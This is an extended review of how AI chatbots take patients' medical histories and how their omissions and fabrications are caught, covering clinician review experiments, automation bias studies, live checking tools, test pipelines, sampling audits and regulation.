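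Patients who use a second language may choose simpler words than they would in their own, such as "pain" for every unpleasant sensation. A chatbot that translates can mistranslate both the questions and the answers. Sorin and Klang cite research on paediatric emergency visits in which a smaller proportion of errors were clinically significant when the interpreters were professional rather than informal. An LLM may not match professional interpreters in every language, since models usually have much less training text in some languages than in others.

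Low literacy makes vague or very short answers more likely, and the chatbot can also be hard to use. People who tried P&P Care during its development had difficulty starting a conversation and controlling its length. In Boston, 55% of participants said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms on their own. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that the study did not fully explore how literacy or experience with chatbots affects the interaction.

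PreA's patients were more varied. About 15% had no more than a primary school education, and 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan. Family members or other carers made up 22% of the participants. The reduction in consultation time was similar at all levels of education and income, but this does not show that the histories were equally complete. Carers' answers can also lead to another kind of error, in which the summary attributes the carer's observation to the patient.

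Requiring a computer probably excluded many older patients. People over 60 made more than half of the Boston clinic's urgent care visits, but only 39% of the study's participants said they were 50 or older. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed long conversations because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. A chatbot can miss more facts when a patient has more to report, and a longer conversation gives the patient more reason to quit before it has asked about everything.

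Psychiatric complaints are difficult for a different reason, which is that patients may not volunteer suicidal thoughts or drug use. The interviewer has to ask directly and in a way that makes an honest answer possible. In the *MentalHospital* simulation, GPT-5.5 covered far less of the patient's mental state than of the main complaint, even though the simulated patients had no real shame or fear to overcome.

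These patients are also hard to exclude in advance. The Boston researchers excluded two people after the chat had begun. Their charts listed the complaints they had booked for, but one wanted to discuss a concern related to pregnancy and the other a concern related to mental health. A clinic that uses a chatbot only for "suitable" complaints will therefore still meet such patients, and it needs to decide beforehand who takes over from the chatbot.

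## Experiments on review by a clinician

A physician who supervises a chat live, as in the Boston study, has to stay for the whole chat. Review after the interview takes less time, because a clinician only reads the transcript or summary and approves, edits or rejects the recommendations based on it. By then the patient has gone, so the reviewer has only the questions the system asked and the answers it got.

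### An interviewer that may not give advice

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement in detail using g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed"), a version of AMIE that takes a history but may not give the patient individual medical advice. They count as advice any diagnosis tailored to the patient and any recommendation about the patient's tests, treatment, referral or lifestyle. A physician must authorise any such advice afterwards.

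g-AMIE divides the work between three agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first conducts the interview in much the same way as the AMIE version in Boston and ends by reading a summary back to the patient. A second agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any reply that contains advice, with up to three attempts per turn. In one chat, the patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, and g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

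After the interview, a third agent writes a note in the standard SOAP format, which has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. The agent also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and the next steps. The reviewing physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side and can edit the note and the message. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

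This design should help with false reassurance. "This sounds like acid reflux" is a diagnosis, so the screening agent should remove it from the chat. A physician would read any similar sentence in the draft message before the patient did. But telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance is also individual advice under this definition. A clinic using this design would need another way to handle emergencies while the physician's review was pending.

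The screening agent also depends on a distinction that people find hard to make. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations, with 80% agreement. The model then matched the labels 96% of the time, but the researchers had based those labels on the two students who agreed most often.

### Sixty cases, three kinds of interviewer

Patient actors performed each of 60 scenarios three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner (NP) or physician assistant (PA). NPs and PAs don't have a medical degree but can diagnose and treat patients, often with some physician oversight. The 20 physicians in these chats had a median of 4.5 years' experience, the 10 NPs had 8 and the 10 PAs had 6. These clinicians all had to follow the same rule against giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and draft messages.

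Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews. They were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. A separate panel of 19 physicians graded the results. Each scenario came with a checklist of ten red flags to ask about.

| | g-AMIE | NPs and PAs | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flags covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
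| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (machine grader) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Vedadi and colleagues give two human figures for red flags but do not say which group each belongs to. The order they use elsewhere implies that the physicians scored 40.0%, which fits their remark that the NPs and PAs were better at eliciting key information.

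On average, g-AMIE missed between three and four of the ten red flags and the physicians missed six. This is one of the most direct comparisons of missed questions between AI and clinicians, because all three groups interviewed actors playing the same cases. The result suggests that an AI interviewer can be more thorough than a clinician and still send the reviewer a history with several gaps.

It is unclear how much those gaps matter. In describing their machine grader, Vedadi and colleagues call the items critical questions that a clinician must ask, but in their discussion they argue that nobody would expect even a high-performing clinician to cover most of them. If clinicians must ask these questions, many of g-AMIE's interviews were unsafe. But 64% may be adequate if even good clinicians aren't expected to cover most of the items, and the checklist is then better for comparing interviewers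 than for judging any one of them.

The human scores probably understate what these clinicians can do. Physicians are used to explaining their thinking to patients, and medical schools often teach them to choose questions by testing possible diagnoses, so withholding the diagnosis may have disrupted their questioning. The clinicians also had no training in text consultations or in following the rule against advice. The evaluators found definite advice in 15% of the physicians' interviews, 5% of the NPs' and PAs', and none of g-AMIE's, although only one evaluator rated each interview for this.

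The choice of scenarios may also have affected the comparison. The researchers started with conditions from the first AMIE study and sorted them by whether AMIE or the physicians had diagnosed them correctly. They then chose 30 conditions that PAs are expected to handle independently under UK guidance and 30 that they are not. Using earlier results to select cases can favour one side, and a set designed to include difficult diagnoses does not represent a clinic's usual patients. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the differences between groups as differences in real practice.

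### What the reviewers changed

The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's draft message in 56 of the 60 cases, often after editing it. A high acceptance rate can mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were too willing to approve them. The panel considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3%, it disagreed with how the reviewer had edited the message, and in the other 6.7% it thought there was not enough information to decide. (An appendix to the paper mentions only one case with too little information.)

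The panel rarely thought g-AMIE had gathered too little, even though g-AMIE had asked about only two-thirds of the red flags. Many of the questions it left out may have been unnecessary. But the panel also knew the correct diagnosis, which can make a missing question look unimportant.

There is no sign that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses overall. They raised diagnostic quality in 6.7% of cases and lowered it in 21.7%, which works out at 4 cases improved, 13 made worse and 43 unchanged. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, so the evidence that review made the diagnoses worse is fairly weak.

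This is partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses left little to improve. Its full list contained the correct diagnosis in 91.7% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues suggest regression towards the mean, since changing a strong answer is more likely to make it worse than changing a poor one. Edits to the clinicians' notes helped more often, which is consistent with this explanation.

The reviewers seldom corrected the history g-AMIE took in the interview, and mostly corrected what it had concluded from that history. They made the fewest changes to the subjective and objective sections of the note, which contain the history and findings, and many more to the plan and the message. Common edits included recommending more urgent care and shortening g-AMIE's long notes.

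Reviewers removed some fabrications. Vedadi and colleagues found fabrications in 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes, compared with 21% of physicians' notes and 14.3% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One g-AMIE note missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then gave its absence as a reason that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A reviewer who reads the transcript can add the pain to the note, but only if the patient mentioned it there.

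Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in the first AMIE study. The real saving would be smaller, because some patients need a follow-up consultation. If 6.7% of cases needed one and each took as long as a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third. The 40% figure also comes from comparing two separate studies.

In interviews after the experiment, seven reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding. The history often arrived as one large paragraph, which they wanted broken into bullet points. They said they would always verify certain red flags directly and wanted to be able to call the patient. In the software, they had to request a new consultation to ask even one question.

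### Why an unasked question gets past the reviewer

Suppose a physician reviews the note on the 58-year-old man, which reports three weeks of indigestion, no relief from antacids, and no chest pain. To catch the missed question, the physician has to think of angina despite the word "indigestion" and look for what happens when the man rests. Since the note doesn't say, the physician has to check the transcript and then contact the man. An invented detail such as "worse after meals" is easier to catch, because the physician only has to compare the note with the transcript.

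A well-written note doesn't show where an answer is missing. However, g-AMIE's software requires separate entries for past illness, medicines, allergies and social history, and it enters "N/A" when the transcript contains nothing on a topic. This helps a reader notice when a whole topic is missing, but it is less useful when a single detail is missing from an otherwise full account of the present illness.

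Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in fields such as aviation have found that people both act on wrong advice from an automated system and overlook problems it fails to flag. A clinician who doesn't notice that the AI failed to ask a question makes the second kind of error. Most of the experiments with physicians test the first kind, probably because it is easier to plant a wrong answer than an omission.

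The red-flag figures give a rough idea of what a reviewer could add. g-AMIE did not ask about 35.8% of the red flags, and the physicians thought of 40% in their own interviews. If a reviewer also thought of 40%, regardless of which ones g-AMIE had missed, the reviewer would notice 40% of the gaps, and about 21% of the red flags would remain unasked. If the reviewer and g-AMIE tended to miss the same ones, the figure would be closer to 36%.

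Reading the note first makes this overlap more likely, because the reviewer starts from the same account of the problem. W. Michael Brode makes a broader version of this argument in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to the summary in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), Brode argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. For example, a patient says "indigestion", the chatbot asks mainly about the stomach, and the physician reads a detailed stomach history and feels more confident in a stomach diagnosis. The mechanism is plausible, but a review article cannot establish how often it happens with AI interviews.

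### When physicians see wrong advice

Experiments show that physicians do not reliably filter out wrong advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in GPT-4o's suggestions for three of the cases.

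Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, reports that physicians given flawed AI suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate ones. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. A blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited as evidence an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

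The 11.6-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the flawed suggestions affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 23 points. Use of the AI was also optional, and about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial cannot show whether AI training affects automation bias, because every participant had taken the course. As Bihorac points out, we do not know how much worse untrained physicians would have done. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) nevertheless takes the trial as evidence that training makes no difference.

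Fabrications may be even harder to notice when there is no transcript to check. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the fabrications in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Vedadi and colleagues say their reviewers could consistently correct g-AMIE's fabrications, but they base this on a qualitative reading of the edits and give no detection rate. Their reviewers were also more experienced and had the transcript.

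A wrong conclusion is more convincing when something seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

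The LLM's help was dangerous when at least one of its sources seemed to support a wrong answer. Physicians who were initially right kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 cases in which no source seemed to support the LLM's wrong answer.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so misleading sources may be more common for difficult questions. But the result is worrying for interview summaries, which normally contain statements that support the suggested diagnosis. "No chest pain" supports reflux, and a physician who checks the transcript will find that the man did say no. The transcript also contains the leading question, but a physician looking for confirmation could easily overlook it.

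Older experiments with other kinds of AI found similar effects. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to reverse a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above a threshold. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgment in 29. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice led to these reversals (about 7%), but the resulting errors seemed larger. If the same is true of interview summaries, hurried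 reviewers would not necessarily accept more errors, but the errors they accept might be worse.

Telling physicians to be more suspicious has drawbacks too. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. Both errors were less common with a model that used tools and showed a reasoning trace the physicians could check.

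### Thinking before reading

One remedy is for physicians to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. According to Bihorac, Brode recommends this and wants developers to build it into their software. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* supports the idea with research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view.

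Other experiments found no benefit from having physicians give their opinion first. In a randomised trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, 70 US physicians worked through written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physicians did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy. Bihorac describes both studies and considers the safety question still open.

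The Stanford and Microsoft trial also found that the physician's diagnoses influenced the AI's. The AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of exchanges when it had been shown them, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician who answers first may be less influenced by the AI, but the AI's agreement is then less useful as a second opinion.

These experiments gave the physicians and the AI the same facts. After an AI interview, the physician can form an independent opinion of the diagnosis, but only from a history the AI collected. Hiding the AI's suggested diagnosis would not reveal that the AI never asked about the man's father. To notice that omission, the physician would have to start from the chief complaint alone, write down the questions a patient like this should answer, and look for the answers in the transcript. That sounds useful, but it would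 use some of the time the AI interview was supposed to save.

### A summary with or without a diagnosis

Hiding the diagnosis could still reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first idea one encounters. The g-AMIE experiment cannot show how much, because its reviewers always saw an assessment and a plan. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) describes a registered randomised trial that tests this directly in specialty clinics in China.

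Patients in two of the trial's three groups answer questions on a tablet before seeing the physician. In one group, the physician receives a summary of the complaint, the history and earlier tests. In the other, the software also proposes a diagnosis and plan and drafts the whole entry for the medical record. Physicians can use, edit or discard either version. The third group has the usual intake without AI. The main outcomes are consultation time, the accuracy of the physician's final diagnosis, and how much of the AI's draft the physician keeps.

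The trial's planned end date was 3 April 2026, but in late May its registry entry still listed it as ongoing, with no published results or papers.

The results, when they appear, may not show whether adding a diagnosis to the summary makes physicians less accurate. Chitla and colleagues planned for about 150 visits, or 50 per group. If physicians were right 80% of the time with the summary alone, a trial of this size would reliably detect a drop only if accuracy fell to about 55% with the added diagnosis. It would probably miss a drop as large as the one in Jabbour's study. Physicians might also keep the drafted diagnosis because it saves typing, rather than because they are convinced by it.

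The planned outcomes do not include the number of questions the physician adds, which would be the best measure of whether a summary discourages further questioning. The physician's diagnosis will be compared with an expert's, which is treated as correct. If the expert relies on the same incomplete history, the two could agree on a wrong diagnosis.

### Whether review is worth keeping

Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue in *JAMA* that when AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, adding people to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse, according to *Medical Economics*. g-AMIE's diagnoses after editing fit that prediction, as does some earlier research. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), it produced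 no significant improvement over conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

The argument is strongest when the AI and the physician have the same information. A written case contains everything needed for the diagnosis, so the physician can contribute only reasoning, which the AI may do better. After a real interview, the physician can also examine the patient, read old records and ask questions the AI didn't ask. The reviewers in the g-AMIE experiment could do almost none of this, so the experiment measured review without the steps that make it most useful.

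The diagnostic scores may also have understated the reviewers' contribution. Reviewers often added advice to seek more urgent care, which could prevent under-triage even if the diagnosis stayed the same. The panel found few unnecessary escalations in any group's plans, but found several cases where a needed one was missing. An editorial in *BMJ Quality and Safety*, described in *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, calls for researchers to evaluate clinicians and AI together instead of looking for flawless output from the AI alone. g-AMIE did well on that basis. The panel rated the overall quality of the interview, note and review favourably in 68.3% of its cases, compared with 43.3% for the NPs and PAs and 35.0% for the physicians. But there was no group in which g-AMIE's messages went to patients unreviewed, so we cannot tell how much of that quality came from the reviewers.

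Reviewing was also easier in the experiment than it would be in a busy clinic. The reviewers had every case open, with the transcript beside the note, and their task was to review it. By contrast, many physicians in the Boston study had not read AMIE's output, and the specialists in the PreA trial spent an average of 15 seconds on the report.

A better test of review would start with interviews in which the AI asked every necessary question. Researchers would remove one red-flag question and its answer from some of the transcripts, have an LLM rewrite the notes from the edited transcripts, and give the notes to physicians with a realistic amount of time and a button for sending the patient a question. They would then measure the share of physicians who asked the missing question. Giving half of the physicians a suggested diagnosis would also show whether anchoring makes the omission harder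 to notice.

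## Automatic checks, sampling audits and rules

A clinician who reviews an interview afterwards has to notice that a question wasn't asked and then contact the patient to ask it. Software can check for missing questions during the interview, when asking one takes only one more message. Clinics can also review a sample of past interviews, which is too late to help most of those patients but can lead developers to fix the system.

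### Which check finds which error

| Check | When | Errors it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required red-flag list | During the interview | Missed questions on the list | Questions not on the list; vague answers; leading wording |
| Second model reading the live transcript | After each turn | Missed questions, unclarified answers, leading questions, false reassurance | Gaps that both models overlook |
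| Patient read-back | End of the interview | Fabrications and omissions the patient recognises | Facts the patient doesn't know are important |
| Comparison of note with transcript | Before the clinician reads the note | Omissions, fabrications | Everything that went wrong in the questioning |
| Clinician review | Before the care decision | All six errors in principle, fabrications most easily | Questions the clinician doesn't think of either |
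| Later sampling | Days or weeks afterwards | All six errors, if the reviewer works from a list | Rare errors; anything outside the sample |
| Outcome follow-up | Weeks or months afterwards | Harm from any error, even one nobody foresaw | Errors that did no harm; harm nobody links to the interview |

The red-flag list is the simplest of these to enforce, but the software has to pick the right list. The 58-year-old man called his problem indigestion, and a list written for heartburn might omit heart symptoms. The software also has to decide when an item is complete. A keyword search would accept "You're not having any chest pain, are you?" as asking about chest pain, and "sort of tight, hard to describe" as describing the quality of the discomfort. Requiring a neutral question and a clear answer for each item would be safer, but a keyword search can't judge whether a question is neutral or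 an answer is clear.

A second model could check both. g-AMIE's screening agent already does something similar by rewriting replies that contain individual advice. Doctor-R1's penalty for unsafe replies applies only in training, so it cannot stop a reply to a real patient. Checking for missed questions live is harder than either, because the checker has to detect something that isn't in the text.

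Outcome follow-up is the only check in the table that can reveal a missed question nobody had thought of. If the man had a heart attack three weeks later, the clinic could see from his transcript that the chatbot never asked about rest. Most missed questions do no harm, though, so a clinic would learn about very few of them this way.

### A hundred facts

Suppose a group of patients could have given 100 important facts in total. The chatbot's questions bring out 64, and 62 reach the notes. (The numbers are invented, although g-AMIE also covered 64% of the red flags in its test.) Of the 38 missing facts, 36 never came up in conversation, and 2 came up but were left out of the notes.

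A perfect comparison of the notes with the transcripts recovers those 2 facts but none of the 36 that the chatbot never asked about. If a second model reads the interviews live and gets the chatbot to ask about half of those 36, and the patients answer, the conversations contain 82 facts. At the same rate of loss, about 79 of them reach the notes. The second model would have to recover only about 6% of the unasked facts to add as many as the perfect comparison does.

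The comparison is still worth doing because it also removes fabrications, which this count doesn't include, and because one of the two lost facts could be a penicillin allergy. It would help more with a system that asks good questions but writes poor notes. If 90 facts came up and 80 reached the notes, the comparison would recover 10 of the 20 missing facts.

To catch facts that never came up, someone has to check the AI's questioning while the patient is still there. If the clinic finds a gap the next day, it has to reach the patient again, and a patient who has just read that his problem is acid reflux has little reason to expect a call.

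### Can a model tell what is missing?

A live checker is useful only if it recognises gaps, and models have done poorly at this. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether chatbots' answers to health questions left out anything important. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra biomedical training. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with clinicians' assessments of 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and with clinician-written criteria for 1,281 answers on general health topics.

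One way to score a grader is to measure how often it rates a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. Guessing would score 50%, and the graders scored between 49% and 66%, depending on the model, the answers and the scoring method. Clinicians using these graders would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the graders would have saved them almost no work.

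The graders made errors in both directions. When a grader passed an answer that clinicians considered incomplete, its explanation missed the clinicians' concern in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the scoring method. When it rejected an answer that clinicians considered complete, the gap it cited was inessential in 50% to 81% of cases. A live checker that made the same errors would miss important questions and add unimportant ones, making the interview longer but not much safer.

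When the grader and the clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 25% of cases and named entirely different things in 30%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician said the answer needed a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. In a live interview, a checker that correctly detects a gap but misidentifies what is missing will suggest the wrong question.

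DeLucia and colleagues also gave the graders worked examples and told them to search for missing information. With the simplest scoring method, this cut the share of misses in which the grader showed no awareness of the gap from 77% to 50%. But the share in which the grader noticed the gap and dismissed it as minor rose by 27 percentage points, so much of the improvement was lost.

These results come from single answers, where the missing item was usually a piece of advice. A grader might be better or worse at spotting an unasked question. The percentages also depend partly on the judgment of GPT-5 Mini, one of the graders, because it sorted the disagreements into types. Larger and newer models may well do better.

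When the graders received criteria that clinicians had written for each question, their score rose to between 85% and 93%. The researchers excluded this result because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to decide which answers were complete, so it mainly shows that models agree with one another about whether a listed item is present. It is still encouraging for red-flag lists, because checking for listed items is most of what a red-flag checker does. When a model wrote the criteria instead, for the other set of answers, the graders were back at 50% or 51%. This suggests giving the second model a list written by clinicians and asking it about each item, instead of asking whether anything is missing.

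A checker that detects a problem without identifying it could still call in a clinician. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had a model review the records of 277 patients for medication problems, and one clinician graded the results. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, along with about 17% of those who didn't. It identified all the issues and proposed the right response in only 46.9% of patients. That might be accurate enough to decide which interviews a clinician should join, but not to write the question an interview missed.

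### Turning mistakes into tests

When developers find a mistake in an interview, they need to know whether their next version still makes it. Rerunning the interview isn't enough to tell, because the model and the patient will both word things differently. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedMistake, a pipeline that turns each mistake into a short test anyone can repeat.

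The pipeline starts with conversations between a simulated patient and an LLM playing the doctor. Machine graders score each conversation and note any mistakes. Another model turns each mistake into a single message from a patient, using only facts the patient had volunteered. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answer the message. If either repeats the mistake, the message is added to the collection of tests. If both avoid it, a model can write a harder version for them to answer.

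In one conversation, the LLM doctor proposed an antidepressant for a patient who took ibuprofen, and said there were no major interactions. But taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut. In a test based on this conversation, a patient describes their anxiety and mentions ibuprofen in passing, and a model fails if it overlooks the bleeding risk.

Of 7,010 mistakes, 3,390 (48%) reappeared in the single-message form. Among mistakes about patient safety and triage, 74% reappeared. Medical experts checked 299 of the tests and confirmed 211 distinct ones, so developers shouldn't trust a test that only models have checked. GPT-5.2 passed 53% of the confirmed tests, GPT-5 passed 44% and GPT-4o passed 15%.

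These pass rates are a poor measure of how often the models err with patients, because the researchers kept only tests that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. They are more useful for comparing versions of a model. On the heart-related safety tests, GPT-5.1 passed 19 of 36 and GPT-5.2 passed 30. No model passed more than 12 of the 25 tests on suicide and self-harm.

A single message is a poor test of follow-up questions, however, because the failure often depends on what came before. Developers could instead save the real conversation up to the point where the system should have asked the question, then check whether the new version asks it. The man's transcript would stop at "sort of tight, hard to describe", and a version that moved on to his medicines would fail. Developers would still need fresh interviews, because the saved conversation would contain the old version's questions, which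 the new version might never have asked.

### An automatic check in Nairobi

The largest test of a live check on history taking involved human clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi. The clinics are staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians.

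AI Consult runs on GPT-4o inside the electronic record and leaves every decision to the clinician. Each time the clinician finishes a field, such as the history or the diagnosis, the model reads what the clinician has written so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow marks a suggestion the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

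Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They found 32% fewer history errors in the group that had it, or 25% fewer after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients. Based on the published figures, about 19% of visits had history errors with the tool, compared with about 28% without it. This is good evidence that a live check can improve histories, but the physicians saw only written notes, so clinicians may have asked more questions or may have written down more of what they already knew. The "history" category also included the physical examination and vital signs, which a chatbot cannot take.

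When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the history contained an error was only modestly better than chance. GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, rated the same kind of records and found a 46% reduction in history errors. This is another reason not to rely on machine graders alone. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The first version of Penda's tool produced too many red alerts for missing history. Korom and colleagues say the requests were not unreasonable, but meeting them all would have required too much change in how the clinics worked. Penda therefore set a more lenient threshold and stopped the tool from asking for history its clinicians don't routinely collect. A chatbot has more time than a clinical officer, so it could use a stricter threshold, although patients will tire of questions.

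Showing alerts wasn't enough to make clinicians act on them. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. After Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who had the tool and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. According to iAfrica, two patients died during the study whose deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts, though half of the clinicians could not see them.

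The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when a patient was sent to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. A chatbot would have a similar problem if it told the patient what was probably wrong before the check ran.

Physicians found errors in the history in 14.5% of visits even when the last alert about it was green. When the last alert was red, they found errors in 33% of visits, so by their judgment about two thirds of the unresolved red alerts were unnecessary. Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached fewer than 40% of them. Among those reached, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

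### Sampling in Utah

Clinicians can't keep reading every interview once a system is in use, and a pilot in Utah shows one way to reduce review in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

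ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the second stage covers 500 patients and that its reviews take place daily. The programme treats only adults, excludes severe acne and offers only creams and other topical treatments. The AI chooses from approved treatments using facial photographs and structured clinical data, which is a much narrower task than interviewing someone about chest tightness.

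Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. As in the PreA trial, agreement can't show whether the system collected enough information. If the form had no question about pregnancy, which matters for some acne treatments, even a single sampled case would have the omission, but a reviewer would notice it only if they thought of pregnancy.

An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% of later ones at random. Counting each class separately protects against a problem confined to one class, which a single count across all drugs could miss.

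### How many interviews to read

The calculation behind the bound on AMIE's safety stops also gives the number of interviews to read. For a 95% chance of including an error that occurs in a proportion $p$ of interviews, a random sample must contain $n$ interviews, where

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For an error that occurs in 1% of interviews, $n$ is 299. Utah's first stage covers 100 patients and would have a 63% chance of including at least one such error. By the 500th patient, the chance is over 99%.

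A reviewer who notices only some of the errors, as the Boston supervisors may have done, needs a larger sample.

| Error occurs in | Reviewer notices every error | Notices half | Notices one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of interviews | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% of interviews | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% of interviews | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

The second column may be realistic for fabrications. The right-hand columns are probably more realistic for missed questions, unless the reviewer has a list of what the chatbot should have asked. Writing that list could therefore help more than doubling the sample.

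Choosing the sample well can help even more. Suppose the 1% of interviews with the error all involve patients who use a second language, and these patients make up 5% of the total. The error then occurs in one in five of their interviews, so a reviewer who sampled only from this group would need 14 interviews instead of 299. Clinics should sample separately from groups in which they expect problems, such as older patients with long medication lists and people who quit early, and keep a random sample to find problems they didn't expect.

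Weekly sampling is also slow. If a chatbot conducts 1,000 interviews a week and a physician reads 30 of them, the clinic needs ten weeks to review 300. During that time, an error in 1% of interviews would affect about 100 patients. If the developer changes the model in week six, the count of reviewed interviews should start again.

### What regulators require

In the US, EU and UK, whether medical device law covers a product depends on what its maker intends it to do. The law usually covers software that uses a patient's answers to suggest a diagnosis or a level of urgency, but it may not cover software that only collects the answers and passes them to a clinician. Makers of general-purpose chatbots often avoid these rules by not marketing their products for medical use, even when many people use them that way.

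The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals who can check the basis for its recommendations, so a chatbot that advises patients doesn't qualify. However, the FDA said in 2022 guidance that it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that uses a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a provider. Companies can argue that their chatbots do the same thing.

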